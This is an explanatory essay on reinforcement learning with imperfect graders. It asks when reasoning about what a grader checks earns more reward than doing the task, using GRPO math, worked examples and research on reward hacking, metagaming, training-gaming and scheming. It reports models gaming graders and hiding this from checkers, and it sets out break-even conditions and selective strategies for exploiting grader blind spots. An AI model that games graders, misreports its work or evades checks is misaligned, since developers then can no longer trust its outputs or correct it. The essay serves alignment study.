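# When reasoning about the grader earns more reward than reasoning about the task

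## What are graders, blind spots and grader-directed reasoning?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at a task and making attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, first train a model to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning to make it better at mathematics, programming and following instructions. Many of these models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and training changes the reasoning as well as the answer.

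A *grader* is whatever assigns the score used in training, such as a set of software tests, an answer key, another AI model or a person. Every grader makes mistakes, giving high scores to some work its designers would reject and low scores to some work they would want. A model could therefore gain by thinking about what the grader checks, and if such thinking earns more reward, reinforcement learning should produce more of it. Researchers at OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have found this kind of thinking in models during training. It is harder to say whether graders' mistakes are the reason, and the answer depends on what happens in a single training step.

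### One training step

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers. The prompt shows three test cases, each with an input list and the sorted list the function should return. The grader runs the function on those three inputs and gives a reward of 1 if all three outputs match, and 0 otherwise.

The model makes several separate attempts at this prompt, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. In one attempt it reasons about how to sort any list and writes a general sort. In another it reasons about the tests, which cover only three inputs, and writes a lookup table that returns the expected list for each of those inputs without sorting anything. Two more attempts aim at a general sort but contain bugs.

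The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a common way of doing this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It gives attempt $i$ an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in its group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they spread. In the sorting group, $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are both 0.5.

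| Reasoning in the attempt | Program | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to order any list | General sort | 1 | +1 |
| What the three tests cover | Lookup table with the three expected lists | 1 | +1 |
| How to order any list | Sort with a wrong comparison | 0 | −1 |
| How to order any list | Sort that crashes | 0 | −1 |

At each training step for its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts in total (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

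Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens (words and fragments of words) in attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. To keep the change small, the algorithm caps how much credit one step can give for shifting an attempt's probability, and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

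The subject of the reasoning does not affect this calculation. When the reward depends only on the outcome, Shao and colleagues assign every token in an attempt the advantage that the whole attempt earned. The sentence about what the tests cover gets +1, and so does the sentence about how to compare two numbers. Their version also divides each attempt's contribution by its length, which makes the tokens of a short attempt count for more, but length does not show whether the program sorts. When DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, it deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that reasoning patterns defined by humans might limit what the model could discover.

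Another approach, which Shao and colleagues also tried, is to have a second model score each step of the reasoning separately. That model could in principle give the question about the tests a low score, but it would be another grader and would make mistakes of its own.

The formula counts only differences in reward within a group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, notes that a group whose attempts all get the same reward produces no update. In the sorting example, the lookup table gets a positive advantage because two honest attempts failed. If all four attempts had passed, its advantage would have been zero. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantage when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A lone success among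 16 attempts gets an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1 for each success when half succeed.

Over many attempts, training strengthens reasoning that goes together with higher reward. A stray remark turns up in both winning and losing attempts, so the pushes for and against it roughly cancel over thousands of attempts. The quantity to watch is therefore the *reward gap*, which is the average reward of attempts that reason about the grader minus the average reward of attempts that do not. In the sorting group, the one attempt that reasons about the tests scores 1 and the other three average 1/3, so the gap is 2/3. These four attempts are invented and so are not evidence, but the same subtraction applies to a real training run.

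### The kinds of grader

*Unit tests* run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, as in the sorting task. An *answer checker* extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer by matching text or testing whether two formulas are equal. Both are ordinary software, and developers favour them for mathematics and code, where they can specify in advance what counts as a correct answer.

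*Human raters can* score an essay or a piece of advice directly, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often collect a limited number of judgements and use them to train a *reward model*, a neural network that takes in a response and outputs a number. An *AI judge* is a language model instructed to grade responses, often against a reference answer or a list of criteria.

One training run can use several of these graders. For R1, DeepSeek-AI used answer matching and test cases to grade mathematics, code and logic. It trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared, and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit reward models in large-scale training. Rule-based graders can also be wrong,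 as the sorting example shows.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses "grader" more broadly, to also include the scorer of a test and a monitor that watches a deployed model. Only a grader that scores attempts during training can reinforce anything, so the narrower sense is the one that matters for selection.

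### Mistakes and blind spots

A *false positive* is a bad output that the grader accepts, like the lookup table. A *false negative* is a good output that the grader rejects. The answers "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, for instance, yet a checker that compares text may accept only one of them. Gupta and Joshi write $r^*$ for the reward that the designer intends and $\tilde{r}$ for the reward that the grader gives, and define the two error rates as

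$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde{r} = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde{r} = 0 \mid r^* = 1).$$

$\rho^+$ is the share of bad outputs that get the reward, and $\rho^-$ is the share of good outputs that don't.

Both rates depend on $r^*$, which somebody has to define. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that reaches a correct answer through faulty steps. Accepting that answer is right if the designers care only about the answer, but it is a false positive if they want valid reasoning. Similarly, a person who needed exactly those three lists in order, and would never sort another, would have no reason to object to the lookup table. A grader's error rate is always relative to some statement of what its designers wanted, so two audits of the same grader may disagree because they assume different goals.

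A *blind spot* is a kind of output that a grader consistently scores differently from what its designers intend. The three sorting tests have a large blind spot, which includes every program that gets those three inputs right and other inputs wrong. The feature of an output that causes such an error is its *trigger*, here the three expected lists written into the code. Errors with a trigger are *systematic*. A test machine that occasionally times out on a good program makes *random* errors, which have no trigger, so a model cannot learn to cause or avoid them.

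A blind spot can lead a grader to reject good work as well as accept bad work. For example, a text-matching checker might reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". A model that learns to write fractions avoids this problem without cheating.

### Thinking about the task and thinking about the grader

*Task-directed reasoning* is about how to do what the prompt asks, without considering how the result will be scored. *Grader-directed reasoning* is about what the grader checks or rewards. For example, "What should the function do with an empty list?" is task-directed and "Do the tests include an empty list?" is grader-directed, although both questions may lead to the same line of code.

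A model can reason about its grader without putting that reasoning in writing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a training task that prohibited macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway and put an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script. Its text did not mention grading. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activations into short descriptions, and the descriptions at that variable included "to signal to potential checkers". Anthropic did not test whether these internal states caused the behaviour. Still, the case suggests that a transcript with no mention of grading does not prove that the model gave the grader no thought.

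Four further terms overlap with grader-directed reasoning, and writers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

*Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, whatever the model was thinking. The lookup table is a reward hack whether the model wrote it after studying the tests or out of habit.

Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one test, they asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in its training, before any safety training, for a random odd number. Next to the request was a stray block of data describing a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4. When a grader rewards what the designers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically,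 so the researchers measure the trait by changing what a model believes about its grader and observing whether its behaviour follows. They also treat the trait as dependent on setting, since a model may think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training and hardly at all in ordinary chat.

In tabletop games, *metagaming* means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) applies the term to models that reason about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's narrative. The model need not be right about that oversight or settle whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. The definition excludes cases where the scenario gives all the information about how the work will be checked. Reasoning about the three visible sorting tests is therefore grader-directed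 but not metagaming, while wondering whether there are also hidden tests would be both.

*Grader awareness* is Anthropic's term for signs that a model represents being graded, often only in its activations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) separates nominal awareness, in which the model registers that a grader exists, from exploitative awareness, in which it considers how the grader will interpret its actions. A model that registers a grader but sorts a list as it would have anyway has only nominal awareness. Exploitative awareness is closer to reward-seeking. Most of the grader awareness Anthropic found in coding tasks, in a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the released one, was nominal. The tool that describes the activations can invent things, so Anthropic checked its verdicts against a second kind of measurement on the same activations, and the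 two broadly agreed.

### Hacking without the reasoning, and the reasoning without hacking

A *reflex* is a habit that exploits a blind spot without any representation of the grader. The blog post accompanying *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that always adds `pytest.mark.skip` to difficult tests, which makes Python's testing software skip them. If training has rewarded that line often enough, the model can add it automatically. In an older case, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. Højmark and colleagues don't count this as reward-seeking, because an agent can collect high reward without representing reward at all. They add that the boundary is blurred, since awareness of one's situation comes in degrees.

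Reasoning about oversight can also lead a model to comply. Schoen and Nitishinskaya quote a version of o3 from late in training that had been told not to use code for its intermediate calculations. The model considered using code anyway, reasoned that somebody inspecting the conversation would see it, and concluded that it had better obey. In the sorting task, the equivalent would be a model that suspects hidden tests with repeated or negative numbers and therefore writes a more careful general sort.

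During the part of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, metagaming became more common while the observed rate of successful reward hacking in the training tasks stayed very low. Counting hacks would have missed most of that reasoning. The result also shows that such reasoning can become more common even when few attempts at the task cheat successfully, which is evidence against explaining it entirely by false positives.

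## Why would a grader's mistakes favour reasoning about the grader?

The argument that graders' mistakes favour grader-directed reasoning has four premises:

1. The grader makes systematic mistakes, so it has blind spots.
2. A model that represents the grader can work out where some of those blind spots are.
3. Using a blind spot earns more reward than doing the task as the designers intended.
4. Training reinforces the reasoning that came before the higher reward.

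If all four premises are true, training should make grader-directed reasoning more common. Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Premises 2 and 3 can fail separately. A model may know that a reward model is scoring it but not know what that reward model overrates. Or it may find a blind spot that adds so little reward, or comes up so rarely, that looking for it isn't worthwhile. Premise 4 is close to a description of GRPO, but training can only reinforce reasoning that the model produces.

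### Predicting the judge instead of reporting the facts

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the first three premises clearly. In its example, an AI operates the defences of the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. Part of the AI is a predictor, which forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the picture looks fine. To forecast the picture correctly in those cases, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, and the designers would like to ask it about the tampering.

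The designers add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People watch videos and answer the same questions, and the designers train the reporter to match their answers. Two very different reporters could match those answers. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer, which is the same as the direct translator's when the person is right.

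Suppose people label 1,000 videos and a reflection on the glass fools them in 10. The direct translator gives the true answer every time, so it disagrees with 10 of the labels. The human simulator predicts that the reflection will fool people, so it matches all 1,000. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues make the general point that the simulator can copy any systematic error in the labels and so score higher than the direct translator.

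Training a language model with reinforcement learning is somewhat different. Each wrong label pushes the reporter directly towards the wrong answer, even if the reporter would never have given it. A model in reinforcement learning gets credit only for attempts it makes, so it has to try exploiting a blind spot before training can reinforce that behaviour. The human simulator also need not reason in words, as it only has to contain a usable representation of the person doing the grading.

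Christiano and colleagues did not think human error was the main obstacle. If the labels were perfect, the two reporters would score equally well, and the outcome would depend on the *inductive bias* of training, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Their example of how this could go wrong uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. In the example, people see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of moving objects. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind every object, while a simulator needs only the people's rules about how objects behave. As the patterns get larger, the simulator can become the simpler program.

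They were fairly hopeful about dealing with the errors. Designers could penalize only answers that a person is confident are wrong, have another AI point out how the person might be mistaken, or search for the few labels that most favour the simulator and recheck them. If 10,000 labels were enough to teach the honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable. Mistakes favour the simulator in this argument, but they need not decide the result if they are rare enough.

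Researchers still use the distinction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) conditions a language model on stronger and weaker kinds of oversight during training, to try to draw on its knowledge of what an ideal evaluator would want. The method relies on the same capacity as the human simulator, because the model has to represent evaluators well enough to tell good ones from poor ones.

### The training game

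A year later, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) extended the argument from a component that answers questions to a model that plans and acts. The paper describes a hypothetical company that trains one very capable model on many kinds of task, with people providing much of the reward. Such a model would learn a lot about its own situation, because people teach it that it is a machine learning model, its tasks include machine learning research, and its feedback reveals information about the people who give it. Cotra expects it to end up like a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking.

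Cotra calls the resulting strategy *playing the training game*. The model makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible to the people training it, and knowingly disregards what they intend whenever that conflicts with getting more reward. Some of the evaluators' mistakes are false beliefs. If the Catholic Church had trained such a model in the 1400s and it had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably have earned more reward by hiding or softening the discovery. Other mistakes come from what evaluators fail to notice. A model managing a supply chain could visibly improve its daily efficiency by making it more vulnerable to rare shortages, and nobody would notice the vulnerability until a shortage happened.

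The obvious response is to correct the mistakes. Cotra argues that partial corrections would change the game without ending it, and Cotra's *Appendices* (2022) go through the main proposals:

- **Better-informed evaluators.** Sixth graders might judge the model's honesty towards third graders, ninth graders its honesty towards sixth graders, and so on, so that it learns to expect a wiser judge than the person it is talking to. But the sequence has to stop at the best judges the company can find, and the model could simply play to them.
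- **Required justifications.** These should work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or a demonstration can settle a question. In economics or policy the most persuasive argument is often not the most accurate one.
- **More varied evaluators.** Different people's biases might partly cancel out. The model could still pick up clues about who is grading, and flattery works on nearly everybody.
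- **Staged temptations.** Developers can offer fake chances to cheat and punish the model for taking them. That would discourage some cheating, and it would also give the model a reason to estimate which chances are fake.

Cotra concludes that straightforward honesty can at best score as well as playing the training game, and only if the training data contain no situation in which the model could realize that dishonesty would score higher. If there are even a few such situations, the best-scoring strategy is to behave well while watching for them.

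That conclusion is about which strategy scores highest, not which strategy training will find. It also ignores the downsides of looking for blind spots. A model that checks every task for them uses up tokens and attention, and it will sometimes misjudge its grader and lose reward. If blind spots are rare enough, it will earn less on average than a model that just does the task. Cotra does give a reason to expect the general habit of reasoning about reward to earn more in varied training. A model that meets a new kind of task has no memorized rule for it, so asking how to get the most reward there may work better than following rules that suited earlier tasks.

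In 2022 Cotra wrote that existing models lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. That is no longer safe to assume, because the late-training version of o3 that answered 4 when asked for an odd number had read a description of a grader and chosen its answer to suit that grader.

### Performance reviews

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes training-gaming from the motives behind it. A *training-gamer* understands the process that assigns its reward and deliberately aims to do well by it, like an engineer at a widget factory who works for good performance reviews rather than good widgets. An engineer who simply likes good reviews is like a terminal training-gamer, while one who wants a raise to buy a house is like an instrumental training-gamer. A *schemer* games its training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

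Under Carlsmith's definition, a model can be a training-gamer even when the highest-scoring behaviour is exactly what the designers want. Training-gaming therefore doesn't require grader mistakes, though they may be one cause of it. This leaves open whether a model could gain from thinking about a grader that never makes mistakes.

Carlsmith borrows an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper that shows a gap in the argument. Someone asks an AI whether it wants to help humans. It could reply that it certainly does, or that it wants many things, only some of which might help humans, and cannot put all of its decision procedures into human words. Raters would plausibly prefer the first reply even if the second were truer, so a model that aims at high ratings gives the first. But raters would also mark down the second reply from a model that had never thought about them, so training would push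 that model towards the first reply too.

So the mistake certainly reinforces the cheerful answer. It reinforces thinking about the raters only if that thinking makes the cheerful answer more likely. If the model always gives the cheerful answer, the reward gap between attempts with and without such thinking is zero. Premise 3 therefore needs a stricter reading. Exploiting blind spots must increase reward, and the model must find them more often when it reasons about the grader than when it doesn't.

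### Turner's objection

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against the claim that a model trained on reward will come to have reward as its goal. That claim is stronger than the conclusion the four premises support. Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In Turner's account, reward shapes the model's computations, and this doesn't require the model to have reward as its goal.

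Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. While the robot is earning that reward, it is processing trash and cans, so training strengthens its routines for spotting and moving trash. Even if it later learns what the button does, it has no motive to press it, because training has never strengthened any thoughts about the button. Someone might ask why the robot wouldn't start out thinking "putting trash away will lead to reward". Turner replies that it might as well think "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue". Both thoughts would accompany success in a room with blue walls, and there is no particular reason to expect either.

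The objection also applies to the argument from selection. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who care about food, friends and children. Similarly, if a model gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

This last point depends on a grader that makes no mistakes. Turner stipulates that the agent gets reward if and only if it reaches the goal. If the grader has a blind spot, reward no longer always matches the intended goal, and on the affected tasks, selecting for reward selects against doing only what the designers wanted. Turner could answer that some other simple correlate of reward, such as passing the tests, will replace the goal, and that a model can pursue it without any concept of a grader. That reply seems right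 as far as it goes, and it leaves open whether training favours reasoning about the grader or narrower habits.

Turner comes closer to agreeing with premise 4. In another example, a person eats pizza while thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding". The reward strengthens that thought along with the others, and the person becomes a little more inclined to act for the sake of reward. So Turner accepts that training can reinforce reward-focused thoughts where they already occur, but doubts that they will occur early enough to matter.

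This doubt is much weaker for language models than for the robot, because the models have read enormous amounts of text about exams, software tests and AI training before reinforcement learning begins. In 2022 Turner noted that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in ways the essay had not analysed. Turner has since accepted that such models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen reasoning that uses it. But Turner still doubts that ordinary training will produce a model that primarily pursues the reward signal for its own sake.

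Carlsmith and Cotra both think the selection argument deserves more weight than Turner gives it. Carlsmith agrees that reinforcement learning does not by definition produce reward-seekers, but thinks goals close to reward are a natural guess. Such goals lead to highly rewarded behaviour, and developers can detect and penalize goals that easily diverge from reward, such as curiosity. Cotra asks sceptics to make predictions. For example, they might correctly predict that a model that can recognize red will approach purple objects after being rewarded for approaching red ones. If sceptics could do this repeatedly in different domains, Cotra would be more willing to believe that training reliably misses an available strategy that earns more reward.

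### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to put these positions into one framework. They treat a model's decisions as the product of many *cognitive patterns*, computations that affect what it does. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions the model believes will lead to a particular result. That result can be long-term power or just a closing bracket after every opening one, so the framework covers both Turner's trash routines and Carlsmith's training-gamers.

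Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a reward model. They draw a causal graph in which the agent's actions affect whether its code passes the correct tests, whether it passes any erroneous tests, and how highly the reward model scores it. Together, these results determine the reward for the episode, meaning one training attempt. The reward determines how much influence the pattern behind those actions will have after deployment, and that influence has further consequences in the world. A motivation is *fit* to the extent that pursuing its target on the graph would increase the motivation's own later influence.

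In a hypothetical task with ten tests, one test expects a wrong output, and the reward model adds one point if the agent's closing summary mentions no problems.

| What the agent is after | Tests passed | Summary point | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code and an honest summary | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Passing every test, with an honest summary | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| As much reward as possible | 10 | 1 | 11 |
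| Passing every test and writing clean-sounding summaries | 10 | 1 | 11 |

The intended motivation earns the least reward because the grader is wrong in two places. The bottom two rows tie, and training can't separate them on this task because both produce the same program, summary and reward. An agent in the last row doesn't need to know that a grader exists, as long as it has two habits that happen to match the grader's two mistakes.

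Mallen and Shlegeris call such a mixture an *optimal kludge*. Some of its parts may apply only in certain settings, and some may be fixed routines with no goal. A schemer would also score 11, because it wants the influence that reward brings. All of these agents are as fit as the reward-seeker. A grader's mistakes can therefore explain why training moves a model away from the intended motivation, but not why the model would end up reasoning about its grader.

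A change of grader might favour the reward-seeker. Suppose the next environment uses a grader that gives short programs higher scores. The agent with two habits has none that suits this grader, while an agent that reasons about what the grader rewards can adapt at once, if it guesses correctly. Training then strengthens that general motivation in every new environment, but strengthens each narrow habit only where it applies. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns in text instead of memorizing every passage.

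They also give arguments against this. Developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one habit for each would be enough. Narrow habits are also quick to run, because the model doesn't have to work out what the grader rewards. And training stops well short of the optimum. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the hacks that would have earned reward, so the intended motivation could keep much of its influence even though another would earn more.

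A low reward can also change what a model believes instead of what it wants. If an agent loses reward for refusing to hard-code the answer an erroneous test expects, training might teach it that the developers want answers hard-coded. This agent has not become a reward-seeker, and it should stop hard-coding answers if the developers convince it that they don't want this. This matters for premise 4 because the same reward can strengthen either reasoning about the grader or a mistaken belief about the task.

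### Fitness-seekers

Reward-seekers are also one kind of model with a general motive to do well in training. Mallen and Shlegeris use *fitness-seeker* for any model that ultimately wants influence in deployment or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes several kinds. One wants reward on the current episode. Another wants the largest return on each action, where the return is the sum of later rewards, with distant ones counting for less. These two act identically when the only reward comes at the end, as is standard for language models. A third kind wants influence in deployment and will give up reward to get it.

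Developers could tell some of these apart with an *honest test*, in which they credibly offer high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even knowing that the developers will then try to train the tendency out. An influence-seeker should decline to avoid detection. Both might reason about graders throughout training, so developers can't identify the motive from that reasoning alone. Redwood Research leaves out models that hardcode test answers purely by reflex.

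Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their causal graph describes a single episode as if the order of training did not matter. They give the example of a model that developers catch and penalize early on for one reward hack. The model may never try that hack again, even if a subtler version would have earned more reward, and then training never reinforces the fittest behaviour.

Oliver Habryka commented that the essay also leaves out reflection, meaning a model's own thinking about what its motives should be, which he expected to be among the main influences on powerful AIs. Mallen later agreed that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motivations, and added that motives are likely to change after deployment as models share memories and communicate. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) likewise warns that fitness-seeking motives are unstable and could become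 more coordinated and longer-term through shared context. If so, the reward gap can help explain which kind of reasoning a model has at the end of training, but it is less useful for predicting what the model will want after months of use.

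## How large and how frequent must grader errors be?

Looking for the grader's blind spots takes some of a model's attention and sometimes lowers its reward, so the reward gap is positive only if grader errors add more reward than the search loses. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative and don't come from any training run.

### The break-even condition

For one style of reasoning, let $a$ be the chance that an attempt gives a correct answer, and let $f$ and $n$ be the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates on such attempts. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, the expected reward is

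$$R = a(1-n) + (1-a)f.$$

The first term covers correct answers that the grader accepts, and the second covers wrong answers that it accepts. Writing $T$ for task-directed and $G$ for grader-directed reasoning, the reward gap is $R_G - R_T$, and it is positive when

$$f_G > \frac{R_T - a_G(1-n_G)}{1-a_G}.$$

Suppose task-directed reasoning gives a correct answer 60% of the time, and the grader accepts 2% of its wrong answers and never rejects a correct one. The expected reward is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.608. Suppose also that grader-directed reasoning lowers the chance of a correct answer to 55%. It then earns 0.55 + 0.45$f_G$, where $f_G$ is the fraction of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. This exceeds 0.608 only if $f_G$ is above about 0.13. In 100 attempts, the grader would have to accept about 6 of the 45 wrong answers from grader-directed reasoning, compared with about 1 of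 the 40 from task-directed reasoning.

The comparison changes if the grader makes errors at the same rates whichever way the model reasons. The reward gap then simplifies to

$$R_G - R_T = (a_G - a_T)(1 - n - f).$$

For example, with $f$ = 0.20 and $n$ = 0.10 for both styles, grader-directed reasoning earns 0.585 and task-directed reasoning earns 0.620. This grader accepts a fifth of all wrong answers, but the more accurate style still earns more, and the errors only shrink its advantage from 0.05 to 0.035. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same expected reward in *Rate or Fate?* for a grader with the same two error rates for all outputs. When they trained a small model on Python tasks and flipped some of its rewards at random, its accuracy rose when $1-n-f$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

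A high error rate alone doesn't make reasoning about the grader earn more reward than reasoning about the task. Unless the grader is worse than chance, the less accurate style of reasoning can earn more only if the grader's errors favour it over the other style, which requires the errors to be systematic.

### Avoiding wrongful rejection

Those errors can be false negatives. Suppose the grader rejects 10% of the correct answers that come from task-directed reasoning, perhaps because it cannot parse their format, but only 2% of those from grader-directed reasoning, which takes the format into account. Task-directed reasoning now earns 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.008 = 0.548, and grader-directed reasoning earns 0.55 × 0.98 = 0.539 before counting any false positives. The break-even value of $f_G$ falls from 0.13 to 0.02.

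That is the same false-positive rate as for task-directed reasoning, so the model no longer has to fool the grader more often to break even. Fewer wrongful rejections add 0.049 to its reward, which almost makes up for the 0.05 it loses in accuracy. Avoiding wrongful rejections can therefore matter as much as getting bad work accepted.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers with a grader that rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the arithmetic, though later than they would have with an accurate grader. The experiment shows that training can strongly reinforce a way around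 wrongful rejection, but it did not examine whether either model reasoned about the grader.

### A threshold in a real experiment

The same researchers came close to measuring a break-even point for false positives. In another version of the task, the grader accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. When the grader accepted such wrong answers 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error and learned almost as well as they did with an accurate grader.

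The break-even condition explains only part of this. The models started out answering about 20% of the questions correctly and reached about 90% with an accurate grader. At the 50% setting, a made-up answer containing "python" would have earned about 0.5, more than an honest attempt earned at the start, but the models did not adopt it. This is probably because the word was rare at first and honest arithmetic began to earn more than 0.5 before the habit could spread. At the 80% setting, the Qwen model moved towards collapse and then began to recover after about 100 steps, which fits this explanation. Exploiting a grader error may stop earning more than honest work as the model improves, so the outcome also depends on how fast each behaviour grows during training.

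The effect of a blind spot also depends on how easily a model can hit it. Egashira and colleagues also tried a grader that accepted wrong answers if their length fell within a certain range. In most of these runs the false-positive rate stayed below 30%, apparently because the models could not easily control the length of their answers precisely. In the break-even condition, $f$ is the share of wrong answers that actually reach a blind spot, which may be far smaller than the share that could.

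### How common must flawed tasks be?

A training run mixes many tasks, and only some have a flaw that the model can use. Suppose grader-directed reasoning costs an average reward of $c$ on every task and gains $g$, before subtracting that cost, on the share $\varphi$ of tasks with a usable flaw. Its average effect is $\varphi g - c$, so it pays when

$$\varphi > \frac{c}{g}.$$

With $c$ = 0.05 and $g$ = 0.40, more than 12.5% of tasks, or one in eight, must have a usable flaw. If a model's honest attempts earn 0.60, its gain can't exceed 0.40, because no attempt can earn more than 1. The threshold for that model therefore can't be lower than 12.5% when $c$ = 0.05.

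Audits of public coding tasks give a rough idea of whether real values of $\varphi$ could be this high. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference solution. A stronger attacker raised the figure to 57.8%. In another set, DeepSWE, single attack attempts succeeded on only 9 of 112 tasks (8%). These results fall on both sides of the illustrative threshold, and they show that $\varphi$ depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the tests.

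Rajan also found that models passed the hackable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of this difference arose because some of the other tasks were nearly impossible to pass, so it doesn't measure $g$, what a model gains by thinking about the tests. Using it as $g$ would give $\varphi g$ = 0.224 × 0.286 = 0.064, just above a cost of 0.05.

### Reasoning about the grader only where it helps

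The 12.5% threshold assumes that the model pays the cost on every task. A model that can recognize flawed tasks could run a quick check first and reason about the grader at length only when the check finds something. Let the check cost $k$, catch a share $d$ of the flawed tasks, and raise a false alarm on a share $m$ of the sound ones. The strategy then pays when

$$\varphi d(g-c) > k + (1-\varphi)mc.$$

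The left side is the net gain on the flawed tasks that the model catches, and the right side is the reward lost to checking and false alarms. If the check lowers reward by 0.005, catches 80% of flawed tasks and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones, the threshold falls from 12.5% to about 2.7%. If the check were perfect and didn't lower reward, one flawed task in a million would be enough, provided that $g$ is greater than $c$.

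A model can exploit a grader's flaws selectively only if it can recognize them in advance. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that much of the reward wrongly given by leaky test suites went to a predictable subset of tasks. A grader with a 2% average false-positive rate might accept 2% of wrong answers on every task, or it might accept every wrong answer on 2% of tasks. The second pattern is much more useful to a model that can identify those tasks. In that study, however, predictability did not lead to exploitation, as the share of reward given to wrong programs did not grow during training.

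Some evidence suggests that frontier models are selective about when they reason about the grader. In coding tasks from the training of a version of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that exploitative grader awareness occurred almost exclusively in environments it had classed as high risk for grader exploitation. Grader awareness of any kind was low in transcripts of the model's use inside the company. Training could have produced this pattern by reinforcing the awareness only in environments where it increased reward, so the pattern does not show that the model was estimating whether reasoning about the grader was worthwhile.

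A model can also use its own failure to decide when to turn to the grader. If it tries the task honestly and sees its program fail, submitting that program will earn nothing, so any chance of a false positive is an improvement. *Breaking Bad* (2026) tracks an internal signal in language models that corresponds to a task going badly. In a Qwen model working on coding tasks with contradictory tests, this signal grew by more than half over the ten turns before a hack. A model that turns to the grader only after its honest attempt fails has already used its best chance of an honest success, so it loses very little accuracy.

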